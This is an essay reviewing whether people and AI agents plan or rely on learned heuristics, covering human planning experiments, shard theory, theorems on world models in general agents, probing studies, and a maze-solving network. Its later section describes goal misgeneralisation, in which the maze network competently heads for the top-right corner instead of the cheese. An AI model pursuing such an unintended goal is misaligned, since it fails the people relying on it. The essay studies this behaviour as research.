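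Another 88 people saw the same mazes while doing an unrelated task, and 80 more followed a trail of markers along a route that an earlier participant had chosen, so neither group had to plan. What these groups remembered could not fully explain what the planners remembered. The work does not explain how people find a good simplification without first examining every detail. If they rely on learned habits of attention, then heuristics have already limited what a planner can consider before it predicts anything.

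People seem to plan especially shallowly in unfamiliar games. *People use fast, flat goal-directed simulation to reason about novel problems* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants. Its model, the Intuitive Gamer, simulates a few quick games and picks moves using simple measures of progress towards winning, without searching deeply. The model accounted well for people's moves and for their judgments of how fair or enjoyable a game would be, including when they had never played it. People appear to predict what will happen even in a new situation, but they use simple heuristics to guide the prediction.

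Experience can make people plan further ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied four-in-a-row in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. As Kuperwajs and colleagues explain, the study's model scores a position by adding up useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and then searches from the most promising moves. It also overlooks some patterns at random and abandons moves with low scores. When van Opheusden's team fitted the model to people's moves, they found that stronger players searched more deeply and overlooked fewer patterns. Practice in this game improved both the search and the heuristics that guide it. If practice had only turned plans into heuristics, players would have searched less as they improved.

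Chess researchers have long disagreed about whether planning or learned heuristics matter more. In 1946, de Groot asked players to think aloud and found no difference in search between stronger and weaker players, but in a later experiment the stronger players remembered positions better. Chase and Simon found in 1973 that players reconstructed legal positions better than scrambled ones, which suggested that they store familiar patterns. Other experiments found that time pressure or counting backwards affected experts more than novices, as one would expect if experts depend more on search.

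More recently, researchers used a chess engine to estimate how much planning would help in positions from 12.5 million online games. Players spent more time on positions where planning was more useful, and the effect was larger in stronger players. This suggests that people can tell, to some extent, when a decision is worth more thought. But thinking time doesn't show what someone is thinking about, and Kuperwajs and colleagues conclude that no theory yet explains step by step how people plan in chess.

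### Decisions over months and years

Kuperwajs and colleagues describe experiments that use simple choices, mazes and board games, although their review opens with decisions such as which college courses to take and which job to accept. They note that most laboratory tasks are not very motivating, take little time to learn and produce small datasets, and they list as an open question whether the results hold in less constrained settings.

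Laboratory experiments may underestimate the role of habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* points out that everyday habits form over weeks or months, through spaced practice tied to familiar places. Experiments usually pack the practice into a few sessions in an unfamiliar room. Even the six days of training in Rafei and colleagues' experiments are short compared with years of driving the same route to work.

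The experiments may overestimate or underestimate how much people rely on planning in major decisions, such as choosing a career. The stakes are high and people may have months to think, so Kool and colleagues' account would predict a lot of planning. Few people change careers often enough to learn reliable cached values, which also favors planning. But predictions about life ten years ahead are unreliable too, and people rarely learn how a different choice would have turned out. They may instead follow general rules, such as preferring a secure job, or copy someone they admire. The experiments on cached values barely test such heuristics, because their participants learn from repeated rewards for the same few actions.

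A devaluation test for such decisions would be hard to interpret. Suppose a student is training for a profession and learns that its pay has collapsed. If she switches to another profession, she may have predicted that staying would leave her worse off, or she may be following a rule such as "avoid badly paid work". If she continues, she may be acting out of habit, but she may also enjoy the work, expect pay to recover or have no better option. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what she expected and valued before the news, and to follow many similar students for years afterwards.

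## How much does evidence about people tell us about machines?

People plan some decisions and leave others to learned heuristics, and a capable AI agent might do the same. But experiments on people are evidence about AI only if whatever makes people decide this way is also present in AI systems. Alex Turner, who co-founded shard theory, sets this condition for any argument by analogy. In Turner's example, an analogue computer can simulate a spring because roughly the same equations govern both.

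Human traits can be used to support conflicting predictions about AI unless the same cause produces the trait in both. One might expect a capable AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly because people make long-term plans and override their habits to carry them out, or to be kind because most people care about others.

### The case for a shared mechanism

Turner and Quintin Pope think AI researchers should study people because people are the only known general intelligences with learned values. Some people care about diamonds, for example, so some process must produce minds that do. A theory of idealised agents, by contrast, may describe nothing that anyone could build. The process that gives people their values may also work at levels of ability that no person reaches, just as the aerodynamics of bird flight also applies to aircraft that can lift a ton, which no bird can.

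This is a good reason to study people, but it doesn't show that AI systems learn to decide in the same way. To argue that they do, Pope and Turner claim that most of the brain's circuits start out largely unstructured, learn by predicting the next sensory input, and change when a reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. A language model also starts with random connections, learns to predict text, and then usually goes through some reinforcement learning.

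The comparison is between AI training and one person's lifetime of learning. Yudkowsky compared training with evolution, which Pope (2023) considers a bad analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and evolution only slightly changes the mix of inherited traits in the next generation. A network keeps what it learned in earlier training steps, as a person's brain keeps what it learned earlier in life.

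Pope defended the idea of a shared mechanism on AXRP, Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast. Some of the evidence comes from brain recordings. Researchers record brain activity in people reading or hearing a text, give the same text to a language model, and look for a linear formula that predicts the recordings from the model's internal activity. The formula works much better with a trained model than with one that has random weights. In some studies it predicts about as well as the noise in the recordings allows, and the match improves when the model has learned to predict several words ahead.

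These results support the view that brains and language models represent language in similar ways, but they provide little evidence about how either makes decisions. PlaNet and Dreamer both learned world models, but only PlaNet planned at every step. A person and a language model could likewise have similar knowledge but use it differently to make decisions.

Pope also argued that a network's training data strongly influences how it generalises. In one experiment, a network learned to tell whether points lay inside a circle. After training, small changes to its connections tended to make the whole circle larger or smaller rather than change the answer for a single point. The network had become disposed to learn about circles. Filan objected that if data matters this much, people and language models should turn out quite different, because they learn from different data.

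Pope replied that blind people have much the same values as sighted people, even though they lack a major source of data, and even though evolution probably did little to prepare the brain for blindness. People who have had only one brain hemisphere since infancy also behave much like other people. This is some evidence that human learning is robust. But blind people still get hungry, grow up in families and depend on others' approval. A language model has no body, and developers choose its rewards, so its experience differs from a sighted person's far more than a blind person's does.

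### What people inherit

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that shard theory gives inheritance too small a role. He cited an analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, which found an average heritability of 0.49. Political values have a heritability of about 0.4, and the family a child grows up in usually has little effect on such traits. Miller concluded that people do not build their values from a few simple rewards and a mostly unstructured brain.

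Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance / total variance

Moore and Shenk (2016) stress that heritability describes variation between people in a population, so it doesn't describe what causes a trait to develop in any one person. Suppose every child in a group learns to like juice by drinking it, but genes affect how rewarding each child finds sugar. If the children's liking for juice has a variance of 10, and genetic differences account for 5 of that, the heritability is 0.5, even though no child liked juice before tasting it.

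Byrnes accepts that genes strongly influence personality and that people learn their goals and preferences during their lives, and argues in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that these views are compatible. Pope agrees and expects most traits to be about half genetic, with genes acting mainly through the reward system. This mechanism explains a taste for sweets well. Filan asked how it could explain something as abstract as religious observance, and Pope suggested that genes might affect how rewarding a person finds awe. That is possible, but Pope gave no direct evidence.

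Heritability therefore doesn't refute the claim that people and networks learn in similar ways. But if genes shape human values through rewards, an AI system with different rewards should develop different values. In that case, the analogy is more useful for understanding how an AI system's values form than for predicting what they will be.

Inheritance may also affect how people choose. In the lamprey, a parasitic fish, separate brain regions send competing signals for actions such as fleeing or mating, and an inherited structure called the striatum lets the strongest through. People have a striatum too. A neural network has to learn any equivalent, and might instead learn to add the signals together or to search. Similarly, in Byrnes's account, inborn circuits evaluate every thought a person has, whereas language models have no such circuits. Shard theory may be incomplete even as an account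 of people. In *Shard Theory*, the pseudonymous ErisApprentice (2024) argues that the theory captures how conditioning depends on context but neglects top-down influences in the brain, which may spread a lesson beyond the context where someone learned it.

People and machines also face different limits on time and memory. Suppose both plan only when the expected gain outweighs the effort, and the expected gain is 0.5 points. If the effort is equivalent to losing 1 point for a person and 0.1 points for a machine, the person should use a heuristic and the machine should plan. So even if people and machines shared a mechanism, we could not infer how often a machine plans from how often people do.

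### Planning as something people teach each other

Elias Schmied questions whether people are a good example of planning. In an essay drafted in 2023 and posted in 2026, Schmied argues that people pick up many separate planning behaviours from those around them, and keep the ones that win approval or suit the sort of person they want to be. For example, students near the end of school start comparing colleges largely because that is what people do at that age. Schmied rejects the common picture in which reflexes develop into heuristics and heuristics into a general planning procedure.

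Schmied's main example is one Byrnes used to illustrate foresight. Someone who once enjoyed prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, orders one well in advance. Byrnes's explanation is that they predict ordering the cake will lead to eating it. Schmied thinks the person vividly imagines only the eating. For the rest, they rely on a statement picked up from others, that food ordered now will arrive in a week, and a learned habit of ordering food when they think about it. Schmied also enjoys cake but had never thought of ordering food a week ahead.

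This example shows why it is hard to learn from delayed rewards. If someone is awake for 16 hours a day and does one thing a minute, they do 6,720 things in the week between the order and the cake. If the reward strengthened all of them, the person would learn almost nothing about ordering. Schmied concludes that people can't learn long-term planning from its results and rely on culture instead. Behaviours that help people reach distant goals bring them success and status, others copy those behaviours, and over many generations a society builds up habits that look like planning.

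But where a belief came from doesn't determine how someone uses it. A person who has only heard that orders arrive in a week can still use that fact to predict that ordering will bring them cake. If they order because of that prediction, they are planning with a second-hand world model. One could test this by telling them that the bakery will be closed next week. A planner would then not order, while someone who orders out of habit might still do so.

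One reader of the essay objected that a person locked in a room with cards and the rules of solitaire would get better at the game without anyone to copy. Schmied agreed, and said that people can learn this way when feedback comes quickly. Chess players learn both from others and by themselves. Others tell them to look several moves ahead, and they find out by playing which ways of doing so work. This fits the evidence from four-in-a-row, where stronger players search more deeply.

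Another reader described moving to the UK. They compared visas, worked back from the date they needed one to the date they had to graduate, looked up how earlier applications had fared, and wrote their own with the officials' scoring method in mind. Schmied replied that the reader had learned to do these things because they wanted to be a capable, diligent person. That may well explain why the reader learned the steps, but in following them the reader still predicted what different choices would lead to and chose on that basis.

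Schmied accepts that people sometimes imagine a dream job and work backwards from it, so the disagreement is partly about how common this is. Much of the evidence is introspective: when Schmied tries to observe an impulse to plan, it seems to be a learned pattern set off by the previous thought. Pope distrusts this kind of introspection because people can at best observe their current thoughts, not the learning process that produced them. Pope notes that ChatGPT is often wrong about how it thinks, although its answers still provide some evidence. The essay makes a plausible case that people learn many of their planning methods from one another, but a much weaker case that they rarely predict consequences.

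If Schmied is right about the methods, people and language models could plan alike because they learned from the same culture, even if brains and networks work quite differently. Human writing contains many examples of people breaking down problems, considering options and checking their work. A language model trained on this writing could learn to plan by imitating them, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen the steps that lead to success. Schmied thinks this is how current models came to pursue goals in long coding tasks.

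Schmied tentatively concludes that models should be less likely to develop planning that neither appears in their training data nor earns reward, and that developers should find planning easier to correct because they can give feedback on the reasoning. Both conclusions depend on how far reinforcement learning moves a model beyond the behavior it learned by imitation. A network can also learn to plan without human examples, as the Sokoban network did.

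*Foom & Doom 2*, by Byrnes, argues that when a language model does something skilful, it is almost always because people would do the same in similar circumstances, whereas a future AI built more like a brain would act because the action was part of an explicit plan. On this view, human behaviour is a good guide to what language models do, and the human brain is a better guide to how the later systems would decide. However, the two explanations can overlap, because a model that imitates someone comparing the consequences of two options is also planning if its choice depends on the result.

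### Giving people and language models the same task

In a 2022 study, GPT-3 made planner-like choices in the two-step task. This is only weak support for the analogy between people and machines, because simple rules or descriptions of the task in GPT-3's training data could explain those choices.

Later comparisons found clearer differences. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports tests of five language models on several decision tasks, including the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn by trial and error which of four card decks pay off over time. All five models won more than people did. They also learned faster from each result, reacted more strongly to the size of wins and losses, and more consistently chose the option they valued most. In the choice formula used for the two corridors, β represents this consistency.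 If two decks have values of 0.75 and 0.5, a player with a β of 2 picks the better deck 62% of the time, and a player with a β of 10 picks it 92% of the time.

These estimates come from a formula that assumes players keep a running value for each deck, so they can't show whether any player planned. They are still a reason not to assume that a model learned the way people do just because it performs well.

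*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models choose their own goals. In each of 144 rounds, 175 people picked one of six potions to brew and then guessed its recipe, an ordered selection from four ingredients. Potions with two ingredients had 12 possible recipes, and potions with four had 24. The participants then took a surprise test on all six potions and on two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others. They received no extra pay for learning recipes.

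People correctly brewed the potion they had chosen 40% of the time and scored 64% on the six familiar potions in the test. They typically worked out one recipe after another and then rotated through them. When choosing their own potions, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people, but they did worse in the test. They tended to find a recipe that worked and keep using it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, scored almost perfectly on the familiar potions and resembled people in how often it repeated a potion and how often it chose an easy one.

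The result weakens the analogy as a way to predict behaviour, but it does not show how the models decided. A model could end up unprepared for the test by brewing the same potion again, either because it followed a heuristic such as "repeat what worked" or because it predicted that this was the surest way to succeed in the next round.

People's guesses also reflected their limited memory. They often tried ingredients in the order shown on the screen (first and second, then first and third, and so on), which meant they had to remember only their last guess. No model did this as much as people did, even when Molinaro and colleagues limited how much of the earlier game it could see, so restricting a model's memory was not enough to make it adopt the human strategy.

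Other changes did not close the gap either. Models succeeded more often when they reasoned step by step, but GPT-5 chose its goals much as before. Telling models to act like the student participants had little effect. The conclusions also held when a later model, GPT-5.4, played the on-screen version that people had played. All these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and Gemini's results suggest that newer models could behave more like people. But even Gemini varied less from run to run than people vary from one another.

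### A devaluation test for AI agents

What a model has just read can affect its answers in other comparisons too. In one study, GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event and calmer ones after reading a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would answer after reading the same texts, and all three predicted the rise and fall in anxiety. One would therefore expect answers like GPT-4's from a system that had merely learned how people respond. Among the studies Schulz and Scheuber reviewed, none that induced a state through text had tested for this possibility.

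In November 2026 they proposed an outcome devaluation experiment to deal with the problem. It builds on a finding that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned which responses earned rewards as well as healthy people did, but more often kept responding for rewards that had become worthless. This could be because their ability to act on goals is weak or because their habits are too strong.

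An AI agent would learn by trial and error to give responses that earn rewards. One copy would train briefly and an identical copy for a long time. The researchers would then make one outcome worthless and test both copies without feedback. They would also check what the agents know about outcomes, and silence the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response. The two explanations predict different results:

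| Measure | Weak goal-directed control | Excessive habit |
|---|---|---|
| Which copies keep responding for the worthless outcome | Both | Only the one with long training |
| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Poor | Good |
| Effect of silencing the link from cue to response | The agent keeps responding | The agent stops |

A third copy would get no training and would only read a description of the training history. If it behaved like the trained agent, reading about the experience would be enough to explain the result. An experiment on people shows why this comparison is useful. Some participants got a shock after seeing a face, some watched another person get one, and some were told that the face predicted a shock. All three groups reacted fearfully to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly to see consciously, only those who had felt or watched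 the shock reacted.

The excessive-habit pattern would be especially hard to interpret in a language model. Textbooks describe long training as a cause of habits, but five experiments by de Wit and colleagues failed to produce this effect in people. An agent that became insensitive to devaluation after long training might therefore be reproducing what the literature says about people rather than how people behave.

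Silencing part of the network avoids this difficulty, because the agent still reads the same text and only its internal processing changes. But researchers first have to find a part that is used for habits but not for planning. If deliberation is itself a chain of learned responses, as some critics of general-purpose search believe, the network may have no such part.

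## Must a capable agent contain a world model?

A theorem can cover a whole class of agents, including ones nobody has built, whereas behavioural tests and probes examine one agent at a time. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. The proof makes assumptions only about the agent's performance, not about its training or architecture.

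In 1991 Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Conant and Ashby had concluded in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But Richens and colleagues point out that this theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator acts deterministically, which even a thermostat stuck on one setting does.

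### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, it has at least two actions, and the chance that an action leads to a given result never changes.

The agent is given a goal and chooses actions, always making the same choice for the same goal and history. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or several sequences joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

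The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but it must come within a fixed margin of the best possible policy:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

The failure rate δ lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy would reach a goal half the time, the agent must reach it at least 40% of the time. This must hold for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small subset of them.

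The agent with two cached numbers does not meet these conditions, because it can't accept a new goal such as "visit room B twice, then room A". The theorem is about general agents, so it does not rule out an agent that does one job very well without a model.

### Finding a probability from an agent's choices

Suppose the left corridor leads to room A with probability p and otherwise to room B. An observer wants to find p by questioning an agent that knows its way around. The observer sets a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways:

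- press a blue button, then arrive in room A on at most k of ten trips down the left corridor
- press a red button, then arrive in room A on more than k of the ten trips

The first press commits the agent to one of these. If p is 0.7, the chances of success are:

| k | Blue: at most k arrivals | Red: more than k arrivals | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
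| 7 | 62% | 38% | Blue |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Blue |

A perfect agent presses red for every k up to 6 and blue from 7 onwards. It would switch at 7 only if p were between about 0.65 and 0.74, so an observer who sees the switch can infer that p is in that range. The paper's procedure gives the estimate (7 − ½) / 10 = 0.65. With 100 trips, the agent would switch at 70, which would narrow the range to between about 0.694 and 0.704.

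The observer needs only the first button press for each k and never has to watch a trip, so the information about p comes entirely from the agent's policy. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives a complete table of transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues call this table a world model.

An imperfect agent may switch at a different point. If δ is 0.4, the agent may pick the worse option whenever that option is at least 60% as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 7, red is 62% as likely to succeed as blue, so the agent may still press red and switch only at 8. The observer's estimate is 0.65 if the agent switches at 7 and 0.75 if it switches at 8.

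### How accurate the recovered model is

The theorem limits the error for each transition:

|estimated p − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the depth of the goals. Ten trips have a depth of 21, because each trip has two sub-goals (entering the corridor and arriving) and the button press adds one to the total. With p = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the limit is about 0.14. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

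Even a poor agent must have an accurate model if it stays equally competent on very long goals. With δ = 0.9, the error limit is 0.46 for ten trips but 0.046 for a thousand. Few agents will meet that condition, though. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that a less-than-optimal agent that acts only on its current state and goal will exceed any fixed failure rate at some goal depth. Small shortfalls multiply over repeated trips, so an agent that is 1% less likely than the best policy to get through each trip will complete a thousand trips about one 23,000th as often. The error limit is then above 1, so it doesn't constrain the model's estimate of a probability.

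Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. An agent that completes tasks on websites may need an accurate model of logging in and submitting a form, but can be wrong about pages it never visits. For a certified transition, they obtain a tighter limit from goals of moderate depth. For uncertified transitions, an observer can't recover the true dynamics from the agent's behaviour. Their procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a familiar environment but can't reveal how an unfamiliar one works.

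Rare events are especially hard to infer from an agent's choices. With goals of 100 trips, a perfect agent would press the same buttons whether the corridor had a 1-in-200 chance of leading to room A or no chance. Richens and colleagues suggest that developers could extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. But an extracted model could leave out the unlikely accidents that a safety check is meant to catch.

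The paper tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. All of them failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the recovered probabilities were close to the true ones on average. For the agents with the most experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at a maximum depth of 10 to 0.031 at 600. But these agents were model-based, designed to learn an explicit model and use it to choose their actions. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but it did not test whether an agent trained by a model-free method would form one.

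### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

A second theorem in the paper covers agents whose goals must be met immediately after their first action. An observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the policy is optimal.

This is because the agent only needs to know which action is best for each goal. If it goes left to reach room A, the left corridor might lead there 70% of the time and the right 30%, or the figures might be 51% and 49%. Going left is also optimal if both corridors have the same chance of leading to room A, whatever that chance is, so the agent's choices don't rule out any value for either probability. Such an agent may still have a world model, but its success gives no reason to think so.

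### Chance, hidden information and narrower agents

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxed several of the original assumptions in February 2026.

The original theorem excludes agents that choose partly at random, but Cifuentes includes them if δ is below one half. The condition is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons and then does its best always has a 50% chance of success, which is at least half the best possible chance, yet its choices contain no information about p. An agent that does better than this must favour the likelier option when the gap is large, so the observer can look for the point where its preference reverses. The limit on the error is looser than for agents that do not randomise. With p = 0.7, δ = 0.2 and a thousand trips, it is about 0.022 instead of 0.016.

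The result also holds for agents that can handle only a narrower range of goals. The goals in the original proof have many branches, because ten trips can include seven arrivals in room A in 120 different orders. Cifuentes uses goals with just two branches, such as "arrive in room B on the next trip" or "arrive in room A on each of the next s trips". If p is 0.7, the branches have chances of 0.3 and 0.7ˢ. A perfect agent chooses the room A branch when s is 3, since its chance is 0.34, and the room B branch when s is 4, since the chance for room A falls to 0.24. These choices show that p is between about 0.68 and 0.72. With two-branch goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n) / n.

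The extension to environments that the agent can't fully see is harder to interpret. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states and have no time limit. After pressing a button, the agent can wander at random until it has made enough trips, and it may succeed without knowing it. It only has to know which button gives the better odds. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, and that an agent whose goals concern only what it observes may not need to know the true probabilities.

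Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers agents that predict their observations. Good performance requires a memory that distinguishes any two histories that call for clearly different predictions. It does not reveal the true transition probabilities, because different hidden workings can produce the same observations. Nayebi also replaces the requirement to do well on every goal with a requirement to do well on average, which is much easier for a real system to meet. In all these results, an agent needs only the knowledge that its tasks test.

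### Containing a model and consulting it

The theorem shows that someone with access to an agent's policy can extract a world model from it, but not that the agent uses this model when it chooses. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

An agent could pass the observer's test with the stored rule "press red if k is 6 or less, otherwise press blue". The observer would recover an estimate of 0.65, even though the agent had never represented a probability or predicted a trip. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) explains that theorems of this type extract the model by querying the mapping from tasks to policies at different inputs. In the corridor example, the observer has to combine the agent's answers to several goals to find one number, but the agent answers one goal at a time, and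 the proof does not require it to combine them.

The number of possible goals is a good argument against an agent that simply stores an answer for each one. By Cifuentes's formula, an environment with only three states and two actions has more than 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ goals of depth two. An agent that handles them all must compute its answers from something more compact, and a world model is the obvious candidate. This makes planning more likely in an agent that succeeds at kinds of goal it never trained on. But an amortised policy trained on millions of a planner's decisions might answer just as well, and so satisfy the theorem without planning.

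The assumption that the environment never changes also hides the difference between a planner and an amortised network. Suppose the two give identical answers to every goal, so the observer extracts the same model from both. If the corridors then swapped destinations, the planner would adjust as soon as it saw a new map, but the network might not. The theorem applies equally to both agents before the swap but doesn't cover what they do just after it. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt covers changing environments and shows that an agent able to adapt to enough of them must have learned a causal model. Like the first theorem, it establishes what the agent knows, not how it decides.

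The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent with an excellent world model will pass the competence test. The agent might plan badly or have aims of its own. If a thirsty agent goes to the water in room A when the observer asks for room B, the buttons it presses and the routes it takes will reveal little about p, however well it knows the corridors. Since the observer supplies the goals, the theorem cannot show whether an agent left to itself would judge outcomes by one goal or by many influences that depend on context.

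The result still undermines the idea that a general agent could rely entirely on rules that contain no information about consequences. An agent's policy is computed from its internal activity, so if the agent meets the assumptions, that information must be somewhere inside it. Researchers then have good reason to look for it and to test whether it affects the agent's choices.

### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

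*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

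Newton's law of gravity had generated all of these orbits, so Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned it. They trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions at the other points were poor. They then trained it on the size of the force in a larger set of solar systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its answers. The program found a different formula in each of five samples, all of them nonsensical. One depended only on the cosine of a cosine involving one body's mass, not on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law each time.

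Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. Their top prediction for the next move was legal at least about 90% of the time. But when researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the right one. It had kept enough information to predict the next move but had lost some other information about the board.

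These findings are compatible with the theorem, partly because the orbit network is not a general agent. It takes no actions, is given no goals and has only one task, so the theorem does not imply that it has learned anything in particular.

The two papers also mean different things by a world model. Zhu notes that researchers use the term for everything from learned simulators to video generators. Richens and colleagues count any sufficiently accurate record of what follows each action in each state, even a long table. Vafa and colleagues look for an underlying structure that the network applies to new questions. A harbour's tide table meets the first, looser standard. A sailor can plan a season with it, but it doesn't show what causes the tides or how they would change if the Moon were closer.

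A later study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It traced part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler orbits with continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to make the predictions more stable. Simple probes could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly from the activity of networks given 100 past positions, and the force almost perfectly from the activity of networks given only two. In each case, the probes read the other quantity less well.

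The first network had in effect learned Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the second had learned Newton's account of the force that produces them. The first network made more accurate long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would not have favoured the Newtonian solution. Probes found the information about ellipses and forces in the networks, but the networks may not have used it to make their predictions.

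Vafa and colleagues say their networks behave as if they had learned "task-specific heuristics". These are shortcuts for predicting, not for choosing actions, and an agent could plan with a world model made entirely of them. A spacecraft that planned by fitting ellipses to orbits could work out when to meet Mars, but it would mispredict its own path after firing its engines, because the old ellipse would no longer apply. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that could reach many different goals by firing its engines would have to know the effects of firing them. It could still store that knowledge as a large collection of separate cases, because the theorem requires the knowledge to be accurate but not simple.

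## Do game-playing networks plan?

Good performance can show that an agent has a world model, but not that it uses the model to choose its actions. Researchers have to examine particular networks to find that out, and games suit this work because the rules are known and researchers can set up any position. The strongest evidence of planning comes from a network that plays Sokoban. A chess network also looks ahead, but its heuristics sometimes override the result. The evidence from a maze-solving network and several foraging agents is less conclusive.

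### A maze solver with two destinations

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the maze network with a model-free method to find a piece of cheese. Its input was a small image of each maze, and it received a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes moved towards the top-right corner instead of the cheese. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.

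Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied what made the network choose one destination or the other. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese gave the right answer 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

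- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the split to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese

The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An agent comparing the lengths of two routes would not need it, because cheese two squares away behind a wall may be thirty steps away. The result looks more like a heuristic that responds to seeing cheese nearby. The two distances are strongly correlated, which can make such formulas misleading, but the direction of each effect stayed the same when the researchers checked it in other ways.

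The team then examined the network's internal activity, which about halfway through the network forms 128 grids, called channels, each a coarse map of the maze. In eleven of them, activity was high where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The network's preferred move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

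They could also redirect the network by raising a single number, out of 32,768, in one of these channels. The network often walked towards the matching part of the maze, but it was harder to send to places far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

In another experiment, the team subtracted the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activity as it ran often made it behave as if the cheese were not there, but adding the vector had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner drew the network towards the corner when added and had no effect when subtracted. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced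 both effects, which suggests that the two influences are at least partly separate.

Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending on context. One reader objected that the channel they edited might represent only where the cheese is, not a motivation to reach it. Redirecting the network doesn't settle this, because an agent that seeks cheese will change course if either its goal or its belief about where the cheese is changes.

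The study is evidence about whether one goal or many influences determine a network's behaviour, but it does not show that the network lacks planning. To reach the far corner of an unfamiliar maze, the network has to avoid dead ends somehow. Mini and colleagues studied which location the network headed for and did not investigate how it found a route there.

### Turner's offer of a bet

Alex Turner supervised the maze project. After it was published, a commenter suspected that the network was too weak to reveal much about more capable agents. The commenter expected that viewing agents as consequentialists would predict their behaviour better than viewing them in terms of shards, at human-level ability or even below it. Turner disagreed and offered to bet. Turner thought the shard view already worked better for people and for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

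The commenter proposed testing DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, on the same mazes. The commenter expected it to learn faster than the original network and to find the cheese in new places more than 69% of the time, perhaps always. Turner also expected faster learning, but would have been somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. The commenter was willing to bet at even odds that the rate would exceed 90%, and saw a 20% chance that it would exceed 99%.

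Turner also denied that the original network was weak. A version with a quarter as many channels per layer had learned to reach the cheese every time in training. Even a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 block sometimes went to the corner instead, although a block that size fills many of the mazes.

The proposed experiment would not directly test whether capable agents plan. Shard theory allows for planning, and Turner objects only to the idea that a capable agent searches for the best way to achieve one fixed objective. Turner said planning with the world model when choosing an action would be "a more substantially different story", but Dreamer does not do this.

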